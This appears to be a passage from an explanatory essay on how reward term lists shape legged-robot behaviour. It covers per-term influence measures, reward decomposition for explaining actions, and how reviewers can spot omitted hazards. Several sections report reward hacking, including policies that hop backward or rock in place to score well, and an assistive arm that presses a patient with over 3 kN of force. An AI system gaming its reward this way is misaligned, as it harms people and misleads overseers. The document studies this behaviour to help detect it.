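The slopes are with respect to the action, and λ is the size of the adjustment. Since Q is a sum, the difference is the slope of the term's own part, wᵢQᵢ. Even a large term has no influence if it has the same value for every action, because its slope is then zero.

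For example, suppose ANYmal is considering how far to swing one hip, and the estimates are:

| Term | Expected return | Change in return per unit of extra swing | Share of total influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear velocity tracking | 1.8 | +0.4 | 50% |
| Angular velocity tracking | 1.0 | 0 | 0% |
| Joint torque | −0.1 | −0.4 | 50% |

The two slopes cancel, so the reward gives the policy no incentive to swing the hip further or less far. The torque term has exactly the same influence as linear tracking, but its return is 18 times smaller, and a reader of the ordinary log would have ranked it last.

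One demonstration of the measure used a simulated benchmark task in which a two-legged robot has to cross obstacles. The robot is rewarded for moving forward and penalized for falling, using its motors and moving its head. During one run, the forward term had more influence than the falling penalty except at two moments, when the robot was about to fall into a pit and when it was stuck. In the second case, the influence of the falling penalty suggested that the robot preferred standing still to risking a fall. The average for the whole episode would not have revealed either moment.

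The penalty for falling also had most of the influence early in training, when the robot hardly moved. MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that it was discouraging exploration, so they started its weight at 0.01 and raised it to 1 during training. The robot made more forward progress and learned faster. Because they had identified which weight to change, they didn't need a sweep over all the weights.

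In a second task, an agent lands a spacecraft. The reward for a successful landing had little influence early on, while the hints about position, angle and speed had a large influence throughout. The researchers saw this as a possible overreliance on hints. Several terms never had much influence and may have been unnecessary. These results are close to what a reviewer who holds the third view wants to know, because they separate the terms that steer the agent from those that define the goal.

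Per-term estimates can also be wrong. The estimate for the crash penalty was sometimes positive, though a penalty can't produce a positive return. The estimate for the landing reward went flat near the end of an episode because the simulator didn't give the reward until many steps after touchdown, and nothing the agent observed changed in the meantime. Adding an input for the time since the spacecraft stopped improved the estimate. The per-term estimates showed a problem with the agent's inputs that a single total would not have.

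Learning many estimates is harder than learning one. A simple version of the method did clearly worse than the standard algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic, and matched it only after two corrections. MacGlashan and colleagues also warn that the estimates describe the policy as trained. The estimates don't predict how a policy trained with different weights would behave, so measuring influence cannot replace a sweep over weights.

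For walking robots the main obstacle is PPO, which usually estimates the expected return from a state but not from each possible action, while the influence measure needs a Q-function. The critic with one output per term that Munn and colleagues added to PPO comes close to a solution. They used the outputs to change training, but the same outputs can describe the policy's choices. If Vᵢ is the critic's estimate for term i, then

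advantage of term i = rᵢ + γVᵢ(next state) − Vᵢ(current state)

compares how well an action served that term with how well the policy usually serves it. A term whose advantage is always close to zero gives PPO almost nothing to learn from, however large its log entry.

### Explaining one action against another

Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues used the same decomposition in 2019 to explain single decisions. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the formula for their reward-difference explanation, RDX for short:

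Δ(s, a₁, a₂) = Q(s, a₁) − Q(s, a₂), calculated separately for each term

The result is one number per term, positive where the first action is better and negative where it is worse. A walking robot might choose a longer step over a shorter one for these reasons:

| Term | Longer step minus shorter step |
|---|---|
| Linear velocity tracking | +0.090 |
| Feet air time | +0.004 |
| Vertical velocity | −0.015 |
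| Joint torque | −0.030 |
| Action rate | −0.010 |

The total is +0.039, so the longer step scores higher. With the G1 humanoid's eighteen terms, a reader could get lost in such a table, so the researchers added a shorter version, the minimal sufficient explanation, which keeps only the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages combined. In this example the disadvantages add up to 0.055 and the tracking advantage alone outweighs them, so the explanation is that the robot lengthened its step to keep up with its command.

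A chart in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares two actions that affect a robot's speed by showing the gain or loss for each of four types of reward. An earlier survey with the same title (2022) notes that such explanations may help laypeople understand a policy's decisions, but that people need more before they can act on them.

There is some evidence that people can read an agent's priorities from a reward decomposition. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) gave study participants reward decompositions, summaries of an agent's behavior at decisive moments, or both. The decompositions were generally more useful for identifying what the agents prioritized, but the summaries also helped when the agents' preferences differed only slightly. The participants' task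 was closer to an auditor's than anything in the reward-design studies, although a decomposition of decisions contains much more information than an episode log.

A walking robot makes fifty decisions a second, each with twelve continuous outputs, so explaining single decisions means choosing which moments to examine and which alternative actions to compare. Comparing whole gaits avoids both choices. A reviewer with recordings of two gaits and the full specification can add up each term's discounted rewards over each recording and subtract one gait's totals from the other's. This needs no Q-function, and it shows which terms give one gait a higher total reward than the other.

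### A log that a reviewer could use

Most of the gaps above are cheap to close. Alongside the usual entries, a team could run the policy every fifty updates or so without noise, on a fixed set of commands and terrains, and record:

- each term's total reward divided by the total time the robots were up, with the mean episode length and the share of episodes that ended in a fall
- the underlying quantity in physical units, including quantities with no weight
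- the largest value in each episode as well as the average
- separate results for each range of commands and each type of terrain
- the total reward before and after clipping

This would tell a reviewer how the robots moved. Researchers could test whether any log can also show which terms shaped that movement by building on the sweep of 95 training runs suggested earlier for the ANYmal list, which measures the effect of each weight. The runs with the original weights would supply three possible predictors of that effect for each term: the size of its log entry, how much that entry varies between episodes, and its influence. Researchers could estimate influence by fitting a Q-function for each term to the finished policy, which would leave training unchanged.

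They would then rank the terms by each predictor and compare the rankings with the measured effects. Nine terms are too few for a firm answer, but adding the lists for the H1 and G1 humanoids would bring the total to 40, enough for a rank correlation of about 0.31 to be statistically significant. If the size of the entry predicted the effects as well as influence did, the framework developers would be right to rely on ordinary logs. If only influence predicted them, teams would have a reason to log it. If no predictor worked, a reviewer who wanted to know what a weight does would have to ask for the sweep.

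## Behavior that no term mentions

Even a thorough episode log covers only the quantities someone chose to record, as reward terms or diagnostic metrics. The ANYmal list has no term for making noise, scuffing the floor or landing hard on the feet, all of which a walking robot can do. To predict how the robot will move, a reviewer has to know how training affects the quantities the list leaves out.

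### Omission as indifference

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) argued in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment may implicitly give the rest no weight. Their example is a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in its path, the robot will probably knock it over, because breaking the vase doesn't reduce its reward. The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also damage electrical sockets, walls and many other things in the room, and Amodei and colleagues doubted that a designer could list them all.

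If no reward term measures landing force, even a small advantage on a listed term outweighs any difference in landing force. Suppose two ANYmal gaits score the same on every listed term, except that one tracks its command slightly better and earns 0.001 more per second. That gait ranks higher even if it lands with 800 N on each foot and the other lands with 300 N.

Landing force rises and falls with quantities that the list does penalize, such as vertical velocity and joint acceleration. Training may therefore reduce it without a term for it, just as training to save energy reduced foot slip in Fu and colleagues' robot. The argument is stronger where no such link exists. If the simulator contains only slopes and stairs, nothing in training can discourage a robot from stepping on a cable or a person's toe.

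### When one reward can stand in for another

A designer might hope that a short list is a harmless simplification of everything they want. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when this is true. They compare two rewards in the same environment, for example the designer's true reward and a simpler proxy. J₁(π) and J₂(π) are the expected returns of a policy π under each. The pair is hackable over a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, for which

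J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Switching between these policies improves one return and worsens the other. If the set contains no such policies, the pair is unhackable.

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen is unhackable with respect to the owner's values, because it never ranks a less valuable set of rooms above a more valuable one. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more. Their rule of thumb is that omissions are safe when all the omitted details together matter less than any single detail the reward includes.

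This protection holds only if the robot must either clean a room or not. Suppose it can also clean a room with some probability. Cleaning the attic half the time is worth 0.5 under the two-room proxy and 0.5 to the owner, while always cleaning the kitchen is worth 0 under the proxy and 1 to the owner. The proxy and the owner's reward now rank these two behaviors in opposite orders, so that pair of rewards is hackable.

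Their main theorem generalizes this. It covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and policies that choose each action from the current state alone. The theorem concerns sets of policies that contain an open set, roughly a region where any small change to a policy gives another policy in the set. Two rewards can be unhackable on such a set only if they rank all its policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return.

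The set of all such policies meets this condition, as do the set of policies whose return is within a fixed margin of the best and the set of nearly deterministic policies. Training the robot well, or removing most of the randomness from its actions, therefore doesn't avoid the problem.

The proof uses the fact that a policy's return is linear in how often the policy visits each combination of state and action. If two rewards rank some policies differently, a small change to some policy will raise its return under one reward and lower it under the other. For example, suppose the true reward is tracking minus landing force, in comparable units, and the list contains only tracking. A change that adds 0.01 to tracking and 0.05 to landing force raises the listed reward by 0.01 and lowers the true one by 0.04.

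The result is more encouraging for a finite set of policies. If at least two of the policies visit states and actions with different frequencies, then for every reward there is a second, non-trivial reward that is unhackable with it but ranks the policies differently. The all-or-nothing cleaning robot is an example.

The theorem doesn't directly cover a walking robot, whose joint angles and velocities vary continuously. It also doesn't give the probability that training will find the bad policies. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict because it counts behaviors that no training run is likely to find, and they stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. For a reviewer, the theorem is mainly a reason not to judge a reward safe just because each term on the list rewards something good. Maximizing the sum of those terms can still make the robot worse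 in ways the list doesn't cover.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, reached a stronger conclusion under narrower assumptions. As Skalse and colleagues summarize it, optimizing a reward that depends on only some of the relevant features can drive the true reward arbitrarily low. The result assumes that each further gain in a feature is worth less than the last and requires giving up more of the others.

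*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition of reward hacking that is easier to test. A policy trained to optimize a proxy reward counts as reward hacking only if it earns less true reward than a base policy, such as typical human driving. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. Under it, a strange but harmless gait would not count as reward hacking, but a gait that damages floors more than the robot's previous controller did might.

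### High scores for strange movement

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* examined what high-scoring policies actually did. Two of its authors rated 257 video clips from 22 simulated tasks on a five-point scale for completion, meaning whether the robot did the task. They also rated 214 of the clips on a five-point scale for naturalness, meaning whether the robot did the task the way the rater expected. The software shuffled the clips and hid which method had produced each one.

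The clips from HumanoidBench, a set of simulated humanoid tasks, showed 67 learned policies for walking and crawling. Nine of them earned more than 75% of the benchmark's hand-written reference reward, but the raters judged all nine unnatural, with scores of 2 or lower. In the example clips, the robots flail frantically as they walk and crawl.

The researchers wrote two policies by hand to test whether this was only an oddity of the learning process. One hopped while facing backward and the other rocked in place, and both earned about as much of the reference reward as the learned policies. The walking reward multiplies measures of upright posture, forward speed up to 1 m/s and low control effort. That description includes nothing about arms, steps or the direction the robot faces, which would explain the hopping. The rocking is harder to explain, because forward speed is one of the factors.

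In another task, a simulated robot arm had to scratch a patient's itch. One policy scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kN, roughly the weight of 300 kg and enough to cause severe pain. The reference reward for these tasks includes terms for contact force, so the problem was not simply a missing term. The policy scored poorly on a separate reward meant to capture human preferences.

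It is less clear how much this applies to a robot maker's reward list. The raters were authors who knew the purpose of the study, although 70 of their 73 naturalness ratings for the humanoid were at the bottom of the scale. The nine policies had also learned from rewards written by a language model that never saw the reference reward. They show that strange movement can earn a high reference reward, but not that training on the reference reward would produce it. The hand-written policies are better evidence about the reward itself.

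These were benchmark rewards, and a manufacturer would presumably have watched its robot and revised the reward before selling it. The HumanoidBench reward is also a product of factors, not a weighted sum. The problem was uncommon outside HumanoidBench. Across the whole study, 11 of the 75 clips with high completion ratings had low naturalness ratings.

### Many gaits under one reward

An omission can leave several good ways to do the task, with no indication of which one training will choose. Margolis and Agrawal (2022), in *Walk These Ways*, used this deliberately. They trained one policy for the four-legged Go1 on flat ground only, and gave it extra inputs that let a person choose the gait, body height, step frequency and other aspects of style. They then tested the gaits in simulation on randomly placed platforms up to 16 cm high:

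| Gait | Tracking on flat ground | Tracking on platforms | Share of episode survived on platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trotting | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Pronking (all four feet together) | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Pacing (both legs on one side together) | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Bounding | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Separate policy with no gait terms | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

On flat ground, every gait survived the full episode. Tracking scores, given as fractions of the maximum reward, were within 0.02 of each other for trotting, pronking and the policy without gait terms. On the platforms, trotting stayed up longest and pronking tracked best. A reviewer who saw only the flat-ground scores could not have predicted these differences.

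The policy without gait terms had learned only one body height, so it couldn't pass under a low bar. The real robot, which is 13 cm thick, crawled under a bar 22 cm high when it ran the adjustable policy with its body lowered.

However, only the tracking, smoothness and stability terms were common to all the gaits. The adjustable policy had additional terms that rewarded it for matching the chosen gait. Margolis and Agrawal also multiplied the tracking reward by an exponential of the summed penalties instead of adding all the terms together, so their reward is less like the ANYmal one than their table of terms and weights makes it look.

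The later *Learning optimal gaits and styles for terrain-adaptive quadruped locomotion* is a cleaner test. Its first-stage policy learned 11 gaits over seven kinds of terrain with the same tracking and smoothness terms. Coupled oscillators imposed the rhythm of each gait, so the reward needed no gait terms. The researchers compared energy use, body steadiness and joint smoothness at five levels of difficulty and four speeds. Each gait was best on at least one measure in at least one condition. Trotting kept the body steadiest in more than half of the combinations of speed and terrain, but used the least energy in only about a quarter.

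They also trained a policy with the same reward and no imposed rhythm, so that it could find its own gait. This policy usually had the smoothest joint movement but was not the best in most cases, and the researchers suspect that such training can get stuck on a mediocre gait. With one more reward term, for the pitch of the body, the same method produced walking on two legs, so the other terms evidently did not rule it out.

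The same reward can produce different behavior under different learning algorithms. *FastTD3* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) compares two algorithms on the G1 humanoid, using a reward that others had tuned for PPO. PPO learned a natural walk, while FastTD3, which reuses old experience, learned a gait with abrupt arm movements that the researchers judged unfit for a real robot. With stronger penalties, FastTD3 learned a smooth gait, but PPO walked too slowly to be useful.

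The surface a robot trains on matters too. *Bridge the Gap* (2025), a study of four-legged robots on moving bridges (not the similarly named ANYmal paper), trained each of five gait styles on a rigid bridge and on an oscillating one. The body-height term had only one meaning on the rigid bridge, but on the oscillating one the researchers had to choose what to measure height from, and they trained separate policies for two choices.

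### Terms that record past surprises

Designers usually learn about omissions by watching the robot, and then they add a term. An experienced reader can work backward from the term to the behavior it was meant to stop. In *Reward Design*, Menlo, which makes the Asimov humanoid, explains several terms by the behavior they discourage. A reward for air time discourages shuffling, and a penalty on foot forces above about 350 N discourages stomping and protects the hardware. Menlo doesn't report whether the robot shuffled or stomped before it added these terms.

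Other projects do report whether the behavior or the penalty came first. Rudin and colleagues penalized standing still only after their robot had learned to wait, and Kim and colleagues added penalties one at a time, each to correct a fault. The FastTD3 project strengthened its penalties after its robot moved its arms abruptly.

*Walking, Rolling, and Beyond* (2025), about a robot modeled on TARS, the slab-shaped machine in the film *Interstellar*, shows that adding a reward term can produce new unexpected behavior. The researchers added a reward for angular velocity to make the robot roll. It rolled when its outer joints were locked to form a kind of wheel, but without that restriction, adjusting the reward never produced proper rolling. The robot hopped toward the goal like a frog, twisting as it went, when the heading term dominated, and rocked in place to earn the angular velocity reward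 when that term dominated.

A list is an incomplete history even when every term has such an origin. Menlo based its reward largely on open-source humanoid projects, so some of its terms may reflect problems another team had with a different robot. If someone lowered a term's weight to zero after a failed experiment, the list may contain no record of it.

*Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) records part of this history. Its researchers started from the rewards in Legged Gym, had added custom terms in an earlier study, and mark the newest terms with asterisks so that reviewers can identify them. It would be more useful to also include, for each term, a sentence about what the robot did without it and a short video. The Reward Reports that Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues proposed would be a natural place for both.

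### Short lists and long ones

If terms accumulate in this way, long lists should cover more behavior. Recent work on humanoids has gone the other way. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, observe that humanoid rewards often have more than 20 terms, and argue that this makes them hard to tune and training brittle. They use fewer than ten and add a term only when it proves necessary. Their terms cover:

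- linear and angular velocity tracking
- foot height during the swing
- distance from the default pose
- feet that are not parallel or that cross
- staying upright, and staying alive
- the action rate

They used these terms to train two humanoids, the G1 and the Booster T1, to walk on rough ground under random pushes. Training took about 15 minutes on one consumer graphics card. A reviewer can read this list in a minute, and it has fewer pairs of terms that could conflict.

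Parts of the training setup outside the list also shape the robots' behavior. The episode ends if any body part other than the feet touches the ground. The software adds mirrored experience to encourage a symmetric walk, and the penalties grow as the robots learn to stay up longer.

The list also has no term for joint torque, landing force or foot slip. The researchers report that robust and natural behavior can emerge without such terms, but their learning curves for walking plot only the linear tracking reward, so they don't show whether the robot lands softly or hard.

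A long list can be misleading because it looks complete. *CAP* (2026), which trains a G1 for parkour, groups its terms under headings for the task, posture, and foot contact and safety. The headings help readers find terms, but "safety" covers only the hazards someone thought to include. Sabatini and colleagues reported that the G1 moved unnaturally even with eighteen terms.

Short lists seem better for identification and for ranking two gaits, because there is less to check and fewer terms to trade off. They are probably worse for prediction, because they leave more of the movement to the algorithm, the terrain and the robot's mechanics. Lists of either length leave out many things the robot can do, and adding a term covers only one more.

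### Scanning a list for what is missing

A defender of reward lists can reply that omissions are easy to spot. A reviewer needs only a checklist of hazards and a few minutes with the list. Applied to four lists, such a check finds real gaps:

| Hazard | ANYmal list | Margolis and Agrawal | Menlo (Asimov) | Seo and colleagues (15-minute training) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard landings | No | No | Yes | No |
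| Foot slip | No | Yes | Only stumbling | No |
| High joint torque | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Joints near their limits | No | Yes | Indirectly, through pose | Indirectly, through pose |
| Other body parts hitting something | Yes | Yes | The robot's own body | Ends the episode |
| Noise | No | No | No | No |
| Stepping on a cable or a toe | No | No | No | No |

A reviewer of a robot meant for an apartment building could use the first row and the noise row immediately. Amodei and colleagues also give a reason to think such checklists would carry over between robots. Knocking over furniture is bad for both a painting robot and a cleaning robot, so a hazard found with one robot should be on the checklist for others.

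The reply is less convincing for the surprises described above. Few reviewers would have put "hops while facing backward" or "waits until the last second and then runs" on a checklist. The scratching arm would have passed the checklist because its reference reward included contact force. The rocking robot modeled on TARS would also have passed, because its fault came from a term on the list.

The scan also raises false alarms. Landing force may be low without a term for it, and the robot may never be near a cable. Knox and colleagues treat a missing attribute as a warning, not proof of a flaw. They class loopholes in existing terms as a separate problem, which they check for by starting from the behavior of trained policies.

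A reviewer can improve the scan by starting from the robot instead of from known hazards. For each joint, foot and direction of body movement, they would ask which term changes if the motion changes. On the HumanoidBench walking reward, they would find that waving the arms lowers the reward little except through the control effort term, and that facing backward may not lower it at all. They still wouldn't know whether training will produce these movements, or how the movements would affect a person standing nearby.

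### What behavioral tests would have to add

A test of the trained robot should begin by measuring the quantities the scan marked as missing, because video is a poor substitute for those measurements. In the assistive-arm tasks, raters gave an average completion score of 0.45 where the benchmark's own measure gave 0.24, because they often couldn't see whether the tool was touching the patient. A language model given the videos did worse than people on the best policies. Its scores differed from the benchmark's by about 0.42 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

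The test ground should differ from the training ground. All of the Go1's gaits survived on the flat floor, and differences between them appeared only on the platforms. Tests should therefore cover the places where the robot will work, along with slippery floors, low obstacles, shoves and objects underfoot.

The tester needs a baseline for judging the results. It could be a controller that people already trust, such as the robot's previous release, which would serve a similar role to the base policy in *Correlated Proxies*. The tester would then check whether the new policy is worse than the old one on anything people care about, including things on neither reward list.

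Raters should come from outside the project, be able to rewind the videos, and describe anything odd in their own words before they see the reward list. A rater who has just seen a term for foot slip will look for slipping and may not notice that the robot is walking backward.

Like the researchers who scripted the hopping humanoid, a tester could also write a dozen strange motions, simulate them and use the reward code to score each one. If a motion scores close to the trained gait, the reward does little to discourage it, and a later training run with a different algorithm or random seed might find it. A search program could do the same on a larger scale by looking for motions that earn high reward and differ as much as possible from the trained gait.

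If the robot does something dangerous in one run out of a hundred, a tester needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At 20 seconds each, that is 100 minutes of walking. The team would have to repeat these runs for every new policy, even one trained on an unchanged list of reward terms.
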